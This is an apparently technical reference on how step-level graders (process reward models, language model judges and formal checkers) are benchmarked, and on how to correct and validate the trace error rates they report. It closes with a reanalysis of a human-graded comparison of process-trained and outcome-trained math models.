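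Annotators labelled all 1,860 steps and could refer to official solutions. The work took over 500 hours and included three rounds of review after the first labelling. The paper describes the annotators as PhD-level experts in one place, and elsewhere reports that a large majority had advanced graduate education in mathematics.

A step fails if it contains a mistake, builds on one, or uses a result without stating and applying it properly. Under these rules, more than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps passed, but only 4 of its 72 solutions had no failed steps.

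Graders that did reasonably well on ProcessBench did far worse here at locating the first error:

| Grader | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | 42.1 | 8.4 |

The weaker language models failed because they marked almost every step as correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed two polynomials were identical after proving only that they agreed at a single point. ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B accepted the claim, while the human annotators rejected it. Some of the drop could also come from Hard2Verify's stricter rules on justification, which differ from the ones many PRMs learned.

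A score below 50 can still be better than random guessing, because a grader has to identify the step that contains the error. A grader that flags half of all solutions and picks a step at random would locate about 6% of the errors in nine-step solutions and would score about 10. Pandit and colleagues are therefore too harsh in describing scores below 50 as worse than random guessing.

GPT-5 was the best grader in the paper, scoring 69.7 at locating the first error. It scored 89.5 at deciding whether a whole solution was sound, so a grader's score for naming the exact step can substantially understate its ability to flag flawed traces.

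Even a score of 89.5 leaves the reported error rate uncertain. The paper also gives the plain average of GPT-5's accuracies on sound and flawed solutions, which is 89.7. The two figures imply that one accuracy is about 94% and the other about 86%, but they don't show which is which. On a set where 5% of traces are flawed, GPT-5 would flag about 10% of traces if it is more accurate on sound solutions, and about 18% if it is more accurate on flawed ones.

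A grader's score also depends on the prompt. Pandit and colleagues also asked graders to label every step, and took the first step labelled wrong as the grader's answer. GPT-5's score rose to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. A benchmark result applies only to the combination of model and prompt that produced it, so researchers should test a grader with the prompt they plan to use.

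The most worrying result for comparing models is that a grader's accuracy depends on which model wrote the solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions but only 85.1% of those in GPT-5's, so it raised false alarms about twice as often on GPT-5's correct steps. All three models that Pandit and colleagues tested in this way caught a larger share of Claude Sonnet 4's errors than of the other two models' errors. A grader that misses more errors or raises more false alarms on one model's traces can report different error rates for two models that reason equally well.

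### Agents that use tools

Errors in a proof affect only the text, but an agent that uses tools can send the wrong email or delete a file. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, collected 1,000 runs by five models, including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, on 200 tasks. The tasks come from four existing benchmarks:

- HotpotQA has questions that require information from several Wikipedia articles.
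- GAIA has research tasks that use the web and local files.
- BFCL tests sequences of tool calls.
- τ²-Bench has long conversations with a user, in which the agent must follow a set of policies.

Annotators labeled each of the 8,509 steps correct, incorrect or neutral. A step is correct if it moves the task forward and incorrect if it is false or harmful. A reasonable step that achieves little, such as a search that leads to a dead link, is neutral. Agents often have to explore before they know what will work, and the neutral label keeps that exploration from counting as error.

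A step that depends on an earlier error counts as incorrect until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Yang and colleagues label dependent steps in much the same way.

Even in successful runs, 14.0% of steps were wrong in HotpotQA, 12.4% in GAIA, 8.0% in τ²-Bench and 3.8% in BFCL. Per-step rates can mislead here too. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks but had a fairly high share of correct steps, because it tended to give up early on hard tasks, which left less time for its mistakes to lead to more.

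Two annotators labelled each run and agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77. Both could see labels from three language models. To test whether this had influenced them, Fan and colleagues had new annotators label 100 runs without the models' labels. The new labels matched the old ones on 84.1% of steps. The researchers take this as evidence that the models' labels introduced little bias, but the lower figure could also mean that those labels had made the original annotators agree more often. DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 both supplied labels and were later tested as graders, so any such bias could have raised their scores.

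Gemini 3 Flash Preview with thinking was the best of 20 graders. It labeled 81.6% of steps correctly and located the first error, or correctly found none, in 65.8% of runs. On the first-error measure, it scored 70.4% on HotpotQA and between 63.6% and 65.2% on the other three sources. Qwen3-4B without thinking scored 59.2% on HotpotQA but only 29.2% on GAIA.

Unlike the ProcessBench score, the share of steps a grader labels correctly depends heavily on the mix of correct and incorrect steps. In BFCL, a grader that called every step correct would be right about roughly 77% of them. Only two of the 20 graders clearly beat that figure. GPT-5.2 scored 71.6%, although it presumably caught some errors that such a grader would miss.

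Fan and colleagues also tested whether errors should carry forward to later steps. They had three models grade eight runs per GAIA task and used the grades to pick one run. Each model graded the runs twice, once with the carry-forward rule and once judging each step independently.

| Grader | Errors carry forward | Each step judged alone |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, thinking | 64.2% | 50.9% |
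| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 58.5% | 52.8% |

The percentages show how often the chosen run succeeded. The rule seems to help graders that can follow the consequences of an error, but the evidence is weak. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so the differences would be two, seven and three tasks. The experiment also measured how useful the grades were for picking runs, and the best rule for that may not give the most accurate error rate.

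### Traces that resemble those of current models

ProcessBench solutions average between five and nine steps, and the models that wrote them rarely went back to correct themselves. It is a reasonable test for a grader that will read short, finished solutions. Hard2Verify is closer to current practice for proofs, though its solutions come from models more than a year old. Of these benchmarks, only AgentProcessBench covers tool use.

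It is harder to find a benchmark that resembles the long thinking text current models produce. *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (2025) presents DeltaBench, which has human labels on long traces from models that reason in the style of OpenAI's o1. These traces are the closest match in form, although they come from the first generation of such models. According to the paper, the labels may reflect the annotators' subjective judgment, and a fixed set of traces will become outdated.

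*ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces did not contribute to the final answer, often because the model had dropped that line of reasoning. The result held whichever language model did the labelling.

When a trace contains abandoned ideas, a grader trained to find the first error will often stop at one of them and never reach the argument that supports the answer. Flagging that step is correct if every false claim counts as an error, but it doesn't show whether the final argument is sound. ProcessBench can't reveal this weakness because its labels also stop at the first error.

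The PRM that Gan and colleagues built tries to follow the whole trace by estimating, at each step, the probability that sound reasoning breaks and the probability that the step repairs an earlier error. Removing the repair part lowered the ProcessBench score by only 1.3 points, but it lowered accuracy by 3.3 points when the PRM guided a step-by-step search for solutions. Public datasets had too few examples of what happens after an error to check the repair estimates, so they used a language model to label about 10,000 pairs of steps. A grader meant for long thinking text therefore needs its own human-labelled sample, with labels that continue past the first error and record which errors the model repaired.

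## Grading steps automatically and correcting for the grader's mistakes

Grading by hand is slow, so anyone comparing several models on thousands of traces will probably have to leave most of the grading to software. There are several kinds of automated grader, and their labels don't all mean the same thing. All of these graders make mistakes, but an evaluator who knows how often a grader misses errors and how often it flags correct steps can estimate the true error rate from the measured one.

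### PRMs trained on human labels

The human labels that a PRM learns from usually mark only the first wrong step in each solution. Gadetsky and colleagues explain that training raises the probability the PRM gives to the first error being at the marked step, which is the probability that every earlier step is right and the marked step is wrong. If a PRM gives the first three steps probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 of being correct, the probability that the first error is at step 3 is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.80, or 68%.

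The PRM learns the definition of a wrong step in the annotators' instructions, and it can also learn the annotators' mistakes. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* points out that PRM800K's annotators only had to match more than 75% of a set of reference labels, and argues that up to 25% of their labels may be wrong. That is the worst case for an annotator who barely passed, so the real share is probably lower.

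PRMs also do much worse outside the subject they were trained on. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on science and logic problems, using the same metric as ProcessBench. A PRM trained on PRM800K, which contains only mathematics, scored 56.5 on ProcessBench but averaged 18.7 on the science and logic problems.

### Monte Carlo labels

Monte Carlo labelling needs no human annotators, only the right final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) cuts each solution after every step and has another model, the completer, write eight continuations from there. The soft label for the step is the share of continuations that reach the right answer. The hard label is "correct" if at least one does. Both labels measure the step's potential to lead to the right answer, and the researchers acknowledge that this adds some noise.

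A trace in *Understanding Chain-of-Thought in LLMs through Information Theory* (2024) shows how a false step can get a good label. The model must calculate 3*x* + 2*y* for *x* = 51,290 and *y* = 90,718. Its first step gives 3*x* as 153,770 instead of 153,870. Suppose a completer writes eight continuations from this step, of which five use the wrong product and get 335,206, and three recalculate 3*x* and get the right answer, 335,306. The soft label is then 3/8, or 0.375, and the hard label is "correct", even though the step is false. The soft label only measures how often this completer recovers from the error.

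True steps can get bad labels too. If a problem is so hard that the completer reaches the right answer from a true step only 10% of the time, all eight continuations will fail 43% of the time (0.9⁸), and the hard label will be "incorrect". If the completer also recovers from a false step 10% of the time, that step will be labeled "correct" 57% of the time. The method can't distinguish the two steps because their success rates are the same. The soft label is also imprecise with only eight continuations, since three successes out of eight are consistent with a true success rate from about 14% to 69%.

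Writing eight continuations for every step takes a lot of compute. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) reduces this by using binary search to find the first wrong step. It tests a step in the middle of the trace, then one in the middle of the half that should contain the error, and so on. A 16-step trace needs about four tests instead of 16. But the search assumes that continuations stop succeeding after the first error, so it can pick the wrong half if the completer recovers from that error.

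Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, trained PRMs on each kind of label and compared them. On ProcessBench, the PRM scored 40.1 with Monte Carlo labels on 860,000 solutions, 46.5 with a language model's labels on the same solutions, and 56.5 with human labels on about 264,000 samples from PRM800K. The order reversed when the PRMs had to pick the best of eight solutions. The Monte Carlo PRM averaged 65.9% right answers and the human-label PRM 64.9%, though neither beat a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to the fact that this test checks only the final answer, so a PRM can lose points by rejecting a flawed solution that happens to reach the right answer.

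They also kept only the solutions where the Monte Carlo labels and the language model agreed on the first error. About 40% of the data remained, so the two methods disagreed on most solutions.

The most relevant result for trace error rates is how well PRMs find errors in solutions with right answers. The table shows how often three PRMs of the same size located the first error, both in all of ProcessBench's flawed solutions and in the subset with right answers.

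| Training labels | MATH, all flawed | MATH, right answer | Omni-MATH, all flawed | Omni-MATH, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human (PRM800K) | 48.0% | 50.0% | 29.8% | 28.2% |
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 18.9% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 1.2% |
| Monte Carlo, where a language model agreed | 68.0% | 68.1% | 55.2% | 56.0% |

Errors in solutions with right answers weren't clearly harder to find for the PRMs in the first and last rows. But the PRM trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels found far fewer of the errors in those solutions, so it is nearly useless for measuring a trace error rate.

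One reason may be that these PRMs partly grade the answer. Four of the PRMs that Zhang and colleagues examined, including one from Math-Shepherd, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, and a trace error rate covers only traces whose answer is right.

Multiplying the scores of all the steps, as Lightman and colleagues did, doesn't work with Monte Carlo scores, because each one already estimates the chance of success from that point on.

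### Language model judges and rubrics

Researchers can change what a language model judge counts as an error by rewriting its prompt, but if the prompt is vague, the standard depends on the model.

The prompt may also include a reference solution. Without one, as in Sun and colleagues' tests, the judge has to solve the problem itself, and it may accept a mistake it would have made itself. A reference solution gives the judge intermediate results to check the steps against, but the judge may then reject a valid solution that takes a different route, as some of Uesato and colleagues' human graders did. The reference answer doesn't help find solutions that reach the correct answer through flawed steps, because their answers match it.

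Letting the judge reason before it decides usually helps, but the gain varies widely. On LSR-Ben, reasoning raised GPT-5.5's average score from 50.1 to 58.9, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's only from 63.8 to 64.4.

A judge can grade steps through the probabilities it assigns to labels, without writing out a verdict. Gadetsky and colleagues placed a plus or minus sign after each step and read the probability that the model gave to that sign. Combining these probabilities gives a score for every possible position of the first error. Scoring several traces together gave better results, but the model then gave high scores to any set of labels that put the first error at the same position in every trace, so they had to correct for this.

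Another approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific errors to look for. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, Weir, Sanders and colleagues (2026) had a language model build rubrics of about 250 errors each from traces with wrong answers. To grade a new trace, a model first condenses it to the steps that influence the answer. The judge then picks the rubric keywords that fit the trace and checks only the errors listed under them. If any of these errors applies, the trace counts as wrong.

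The judge's mistakes add up over many checks. If it checks a sound trace for 40 possible errors and has a 1% chance of wrongly reporting each one, it has a 33% chance of flagging the trace (1 − 0.99⁴⁰), assuming the mistakes are independent. Condensing the trace removes abandoned ideas, which is appropriate if they don't count as errors, but it may also remove the faulty step.

Weir and colleagues found that rubrics made judges up to 11.6% more accurate at telling whether a trace's final answer was wrong. The rubrics list errors that are likely to produce wrong answers, so this result doesn't show how well judges using them detect flawed traces with right answers.

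### Formal and symbolic checkers

A formal checker applies fixed rules to each step. Lean does this for proofs, and planning software can do it for problems where every action has a known effect. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* used such software to label about 985,000 actions in 14,714 problems. Some of the problems were Sokoban puzzles, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The examples below are invented.

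| Label | Example in Sokoban | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Not executable | Pushing a box through a wall | 0 |
| Dead end | Pushing a box into a corner where it gets stuck | 0.25 |
| Backtracking | Walking away from the boxes and having to return | 0.5 |
| Suboptimal | Taking a longer route without retracing any steps | 0.75 |
| Optimal | Making a move that belongs to a best possible plan | 1 |

Only the first label marks a broken rule. The other labels measure how useful a move is, since a move such as pushing a box into a corner can be legal but a bad idea. An evaluator checking whether the steps are valid should count only the moves that can't be carried out.

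The labels are very reliable because a program generated the actions and turned them into sentences. Text that a language model has written freely is harder to check, since someone first has to translate each sentence into a formal action. A mistranslation can make a sound step fail, as happened with some of the Lean proofs.

### The errors that judges and PRMs make

LSR-Ben contains 3,595 solutions by 15 models in nine fields, including biology, physics and several kinds of logical reasoning. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each flawed solution. Sun and colleagues tested the four best language model judges and the four best PRMs on the flawed solutions. They counted how often each grader flagged a step before the first real error, and how often it passed that error without flagging it. The last column shows each grader's average result on sound solutions across the nine fields.

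| Grader | Flagged too early | Missed the first error | Sound traces passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 41.7% | 18.1% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24.3% | 24.4% | 87% |
| Kimi K2 | 22.4% | 35.8% | 65% |
| Universal-PRM-7B | 34.4% | 41.2% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5-PRM-7B-PDDL | 20.4% | 58.5% | 67% |
| VersaPRM | 19.6% | 54.4% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 16.6% | 56.7% | 82% |

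On average, the judges flagged a step before the first error in 28.6% of flawed traces and missed the first error in 26.6%. The PRMs flagged too early in 22.7% and missed the error in 52.7%. Sun and colleagues conclude that, relative to each other, judges tend to flag too many errors and PRMs too few. Both were generally less accurate on flawed traces than on sound ones.

The results clearly support the conclusion about PRMs, but the evidence against the judges is weaker. Excluding GPT-5.5, the judges flagged too early in 24.2% of flawed traces, close to the PRMs' average. On sound traces, where every flag is a false alarm, the judges passed 73% on average and the PRMs 62%, so the PRMs in this group raised more false alarms as well as missing more errors.

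For a trace error rate, a grader catches a flawed trace even if it flags a step before the first error. The judges' sensitivity therefore averaged at least 73%, and the process reward models' at least 47%.

Graders also miss some types of error more often than others. The PRMs missed 67% of errors that came from false background knowledge, while the judges missed 29%. The judges did worst on calculation errors, missing 36%. If two models make different kinds of mistakes, a grader could therefore make them look more or less alike than they are.

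### Choosing a cutoff

Many PRMs return a score for each step, and the evaluator has to choose a cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Sun and colleagues chose cutoffs for Universal-PRM-7B and VersaPRM separately for each field, using the one that gave the best benchmark score on 40 traces, half of them sound. With so few traces, a grader that passes 18 of 20 sound ones could have a true specificity anywhere from about 70% to 97%. The small sample may partly explain why both PRMs passed only about half of the sound traces in the full test.

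The cutoff with the best benchmark score may also be a poor choice for measuring how often rare errors occur. Suppose a high cutoff gives a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, while a low cutoff gives 0.70 and 0.97. The high cutoff has the better ProcessBench-style score, 0.87 against 0.81. But if 5% of traces are flawed, the grader flags 18.8% of traces with the high cutoff and 6.4% with the low one.

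Longer traces produce more false alarms because a single low score flags the whole trace. If 2% of correct steps fall below the cutoff and the scores are independent, the grader will flag about 10% of sound traces with five steps and 40% of those with 25 steps.

Researchers who train a PRM on Monte Carlo labels need another cutoff to turn soft labels into hard ones. Zhang and colleagues tried several cutoffs and got the best results by labelling a step wrong only if all eight continuations failed.

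### Does a judge prefer its own model family?

A judge might be more lenient with text from a related model. On Hard2Verify, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed more of the correct steps in its own solutions than in GPT-5's. But its own correct steps may have been easier to check.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two judges, Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, on Gemma 3's and Qwen 2.5's answers to biology questions. The judges marked whole responses as right or wrong, not individual steps. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but the Gemma 4 judge rated Gemma 3 11.5 points less accurate, even though both Gemma models are from the same family. Mistral Large rated it 12.7 points less accurate. The 1.2-point difference between the judges could be due to a slight preference by Gemma 4 for its own family, or to chance.

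This evidence is too limited to show whether judges are generally biased toward their own model family. A proper test needs judges from two families, traces from both families, and human labels. If each judge raises fewer false alarms on its own family's traces, it is probably biased toward them. If both judges raise fewer on the same family's traces, those traces are probably easier to grade.

### Correcting the reported rate

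Let *t* be the true trace error rate and *r* the rate that the grader reports. The grader flags some flawed traces, depending on its sensitivity, and some sound ones, depending on its specificity:

*r* = *t* × sensitivity + (1 − *t*) × (1 − specificity)

Collecting the terms that contain *t* gives:

*r* = *t* × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

Solving for *t* gives the correction:

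true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for language model judges, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for reporting their results. (Lee and colleagues and Fiedler count a correct response as the positive result, so their "sensitivity" is what this reference calls specificity, and the other way round.)

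Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the true error rates of two models are 4% and 12%. The grader reports:

- first model: 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.15 = 18%
- second model: 0.12 × 0.90 + 0.88 × 0.15 = 24%

The second model makes three times as many errors, but its reported rate is only a third higher. The correction recovers the true rates, since (0.18 − 0.15) / 0.75 is 4% and (0.24 − 0.15) / 0.75 is 12%.

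The corrected rate can also be negative if the grader reports fewer errors than its false alarms alone should produce. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses the correction formula to estimate how often pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The judge's specificity was 91 out of 94, so any reported share below 3.2% would give a negative estimate, which the researchers set to zero. If a trace error rate is set to zero this way, it is too low for the grader to measure, but some traces may still contain errors.

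### When the grader treats two models differently

The same correction works for two models only if the grader is equally accurate on both. Suppose the first model writes longer traces, and the grader's specificity on them is 0.80 instead of 0.85. The first model's reported rate is then 0.04 × 0.90 + 0.96 × 0.20, or 22.8%, which nearly closes the gap with the second model's 24%. If the specificity fell below about 0.79, the first model would look worse than the second.

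Even a few extra steps can make a grader wrongly reject more sound traces. If every correct step has the same chance of a false alarm, a grader that passes 85% of sound traces with 8 steps will pass about 80% of those with 11 steps.

Correcting the first model's rate with the old specificity of 0.85 gives (0.228 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 10.4%. Using the right specificity of 0.80 gives (0.228 − 0.20) / 0.70, or 4%. Dividing by sensitivity + specificity − 1 magnifies any error in the specificity, especially if the grader is poor.

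Fiedler's biology results show how badly this can go wrong. For Gemma 3's responses, sensitivity + specificity − 1 was only 0.09 with Mistral Large as the grader and 0.18 with Gemma 4. For Qwen 2.5's responses, it was 0.38 and 0.53. Gemma 3's true lead over Qwen 2.5 was 4.8 percentage points, and the table shows the estimated leads.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 as judge |
|---|---|---|
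| No correction | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to 52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to 34.6) |
| PPI++ | 14.9 | 13.7 |

Using the same correction for both models gave a worse result than no correction, and the true value fell well outside its confidence intervals. Correcting each model separately avoided this false confidence, but the 95% intervals (in brackets) were too wide to be useful. PPI++, a method that relies more on human labels, correctly identified the better model but overestimated its lead.

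The two models were almost equally accurate on mathematics questions, with a true difference of 0.3 points. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 didn't differ significantly between the models on these questions. The shared correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. Finding no significant difference in grader accuracy therefore isn't enough to justify a shared correction.

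### How precise a corrected rate is

A corrected rate is uncertain because the grader has read only a sample of the model's traces, and because human labels give only an estimate of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader reads *n* traces, and people have labelled separate sets of *f* flawed and *s* sound ones. Lee and colleagues build their interval from this approximate variance:

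variance = [*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *t*² × sens(1 − sens)/*f* + (1 − *t*)² × spec(1 − spec)/*s*] / (sens + spec − 1)²

They then make small adjustments so that the interval also works with small samples.

In the original example, suppose the grader grades 1,000 traces from each model, and people label 50 flawed and 200 sound traces for each. The 95% intervals run from 0% to about 11% for the first model and from about 5% to 19% for the second. The intervals overlap too much to show reliably which model makes more errors, even though one rate is three times the other. Most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the specificity, because most of the traces are sound.

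The grader may be unnecessary when evaluating a single model. If people labelled a random sample of 200 traces from the first model, that sample alone would estimate the 4% to within about 2.7 percentage points. The correction formula mainly saves work when one set of human labels can be used for several models, but that requires the grader to be equally accurate on all of them.

PPI++ starts from the human estimate and uses the grader only to adjust it:

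estimate = human rate in the sample + weight × (grader's rate on the other traces − grader's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find errors in 5% of a sample, while the grader flags 20% of the sample and 18% of the other traces. The sample probably contains slightly more flawed traces than the rest, so the estimate should come down. Giving the difference between the grader's two rates a weight of 0.2 produces an estimate of 5% + 0.2 × (18% − 20%), or 4.6%. The method uses the weight that makes the estimate most precise. A poor grader gets a weight near zero, so the estimate then depends almost entirely on the human labels.

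How much the grader helps depends heavily on its specificity. When errors are rare, a grader that raises many false alarms adds very little. For the first model, with 200 human labels and 1,000 other traces that only the grader has labeled, the grader's verdicts are equivalent to about 28 extra human labels at a specificity of 0.85 and about 280 at 0.99.

### Validating a grader

Before comparing models, an evaluator can test the grader as follows:

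1. **Fix the rules.** Choose the definition of a wrong step, the text to grade, the prompt and any cutoff before collecting the final human labels. Use different traces to choose the cutoff, because a cutoff tuned on the validation sample will make the grader look better than it is.
2. **Draw a random sample from each model.** Use only traces with right answers, and give the models the same problems where possible. A grader's accuracy on wrong answers, or on another model's traces, may not carry over.
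3. **Have people label the sample.** At least two people should read each trace without seeing the grader's verdict or the model's name, and someone should settle their disagreements. The correction treats the human labels as the truth, so any error that everyone misses will also be missing from the corrected rate.
4. **Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model.** Report the counts as well. If 4% of traces are flawed, a sample of 200 contains only about eight flawed ones. A grader that catches seven of them could have a sensitivity anywhere from about 53% to 98%. Sensitivity + specificity − 1 isn't enough by itself, because it is 0.75 for a grader with 0.90 and 0.85 and for one with 0.95 and 0.80. They would report a true rate of 4% as 18% and 23%.
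5. **Calculate intervals that include the grader's errors.** One way is to resample the data many times. Each round draws problems at random with replacement, keeping the different models' traces on a problem together, and redraws the human-labelled sample too. It then recalculates the corrected rates and the difference between them. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* uses 10,000 rounds and redraws both the papers and the judge's sensitivity and specificity.
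6. **Report the raw and corrected rates together.** If the grader is poor, or its accuracy differs a lot between models, Fiedler recommends making a weaker claim instead of picking the method with the most favourable result. The evaluator can also fall back on the human labels, which estimate each model's error rate without the grader.

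## The human-graded comparison of process-trained and outcome-trained models

Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, ran what they describe as the first comprehensive comparison of process-based and outcome-based training on a natural language task. They trained every model from the same base model and had people grade the steps. Both kinds of training produced similar shares of correct answers, but the outcome-trained models had higher trace error rates. The size of this gap depends heavily on how one combines the two graders' labels.

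### How the researchers trained the models

The base model had 70 billion parameters. The problems came from GSM8K, with 7,118 for training, 256 for validation and 1,319 for testing. Each model began in one of two ways:

- **Few-shot prompting.** The base model sees five problems with worked solutions in its prompt. It never receives any other human-written steps.
- **Supervised fine-tuning (SFT).** The base model learns to imitate GSM8K's human-written solutions, which makes this process-based training.

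Some models then went through reinforcement learning (RL). The researchers used expert iteration, in which a model writes many solutions, a rule picks some of them, and the model trains on those before the next round. They tried three rules:

- **Final-answer RL** keeps solutions that end in the right answer, out of 96 per problem.
- **ORM-based RL** keeps the one solution out of 96 that an outcome reward model scores highest.
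- **PRM-based RL** works one step at a time. The model writes 96 candidates for the next step, a process reward model picks one, and the model continues from there.

Few-shot prompting followed by final-answer RL is the most outcome-based of these combinations. It needs one to four tokens of human input per question, while SFT needs hundreds.

At test time, every model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers picked one. With majority voting, they picked a random solution from those that gave the most common answer. With reranking, a reward model scored all 96 solutions, and the researchers added up the scores for each answer. They then picked the highest-scoring solution that gave the answer with the highest total. The trace error rates therefore apply to a solution chosen from 96, and nobody measured the rate for a single attempt.

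For each of ten models, two people read each of 200 solutions that reached the right answer. The readers agreed only modestly on which traces were flawed (a kappa of 0.34).

### Results for the ten models

The figure before the brackets is the average. The brackets contain the rate when both graders have to flag a trace, then the rate when one is enough. The last column isn't in the paper but follows from the other two rates.

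| Training | How they picked the solution | Wrong final answers | Trace error rate | Right and sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) | 61.4% |
| SFT + final-answer RL | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% (4.6–19.6) | 70.1% |
| SFT | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) | 68.8% |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 73.1% |
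| SFT + final-answer RL | ORM | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 82.6% |
| SFT | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) | 81.5% |
| SFT | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) | 82.9% |
| Few-shot + ORM-based RL | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | 81.5% |
| SFT + ORM-based RL | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 84.3% |
| SFT + PRM-based RL | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) | 83.8% |

The main comparison is between final-answer RL (first row) and SFT (third row). Their final-answer error rates were similar, at 23.5% and 22.3%, but their trace error rates were 19.8% and 11.4%. When an ORM picked the solutions, the trace error rates fell to 12.4% and 4.4%.

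These gaps don't show that final-answer RL made the model's reasoning worse. The graders never read solutions from the few-shot model before RL, so its trace error rate could have been above or below 19.8%. In the closest test, Uesato and colleagues applied final-answer RL to the SFT model. Its trace error rate rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, which they say isn't statistically significant. The rate fell from 4.8% to 4.6% when counting only traces that both graders flagged, and from 4.4% to 3.7% when an ORM picked the solutions.

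A more cautious reading is that imitating human solutions lowered the trace error rate, and that rewarding correct answers afterwards didn't undo this. This was a mild test, though, because this version of final-answer RL trained on only one randomly chosen correct solution per problem in each round.

### How the results change with the grading rule

The table below repeats the comparisons under each rule, using figures calculated from the published ranges. These figures don't appear in the paper. Each cell gives the difference in trace error rates in percentage points, followed by *z*, the difference divided by its standard error. Chance alone rarely produces a *z* above 2. The calculation assumes 200 independent traces per model.

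| Comparison | Both graders flag | Average | Either grader flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot + final-answer RL minus SFT, majority vote | 3.1 (*z* = 1.3) | 8.4 (2.9) | 13.7 (3.2) |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL minus SFT, ORM | 1.5 (1.3) | 8.0 (4.0) | 14.5 (4.0) |
| Few-shot + final-answer RL minus few-shot + ORM-based RL, both with an ORM | −0.5 (−0.3) | 6.9 (3.2) | 14.4 (4.0) |
| SFT with majority vote minus SFT with an ORM | 4.2 (2.6) | 7.0 (3.3) | 9.7 (2.9) |

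In the first row, the low ends of the ranges correspond to about 16 flawed traces for the outcome-trained model and 10 for the SFT model. A difference of six traces could easily be chance. If one flag is enough, the counts are about 63 and 36, which is hard to explain by chance. (The published percentages aren't multiples of 0.5, so the researchers probably counted slightly fewer than 200 traces for some models. This changes the smaller counts by about one.)

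The outcome-trained model does worse than the SFT model under all three rules. The gap varies from 3.1 to 13.7 points, but the outcome-trained model consistently has 1.6 to 1.8 times as many flawed traces. This ratio is imprecise when both graders have to agree, because only 16 outcome-trained and 10 SFT traces then count as flawed, and the 95% interval runs from about 0.8 to 3.6.

Most of the average gap comes from traces that only one grader flagged. These make up 23.8% of the outcome-trained model's traces and 13.2% of the SFT model's. Random false alarms would be about equally common for both models, so the graders were probably reacting to something in the outcome-trained model's writing.

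The graders may have disagreed because one noticed real but subtle errors that the other missed, or because of the traces' style. They had GSM8K's reference solution beside each trace, and the SFT model had learned to imitate solutions of that kind. Its traces may have been easier to follow and to match against the reference, even where the other model's reasoning was equally sound. The published figures can't separate these explanations, though a third reader for the disputed traces could have helped.

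In the third row, the rule for combining the two graders' judgments changes the direction of the effect as well as its size. Training against an ORM instead of the right answers lowered the average rate from 12.4% to 5.5%, which Uesato and colleagues say closes much of the gap with process-based training. But if both graders have to flag a trace, the rate rises from 2.1% to 2.6%, or from about four traces to five, so the improvement comes entirely from traces that only one grader flagged.

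The last row is more convincing. Using an ORM to choose among the SFT model's solutions reduced the trace error rate under all three rules. When both graders had to agree, the number of traces with errors fell from about 10 to 1. The SFT model was the same in both cases, so better selection alone made a clear difference.

### Each model answers a different set of problems

The ten models didn't all get the same problems right, so their trace error rates cover different problems. The few-shot model with final-answer RL solved 76.5% of the test problems with majority voting, and the SFT model solved 77.7%. Both must have solved at least 54.2% of the test problems, which is 71% of those the outcome-trained model solved.

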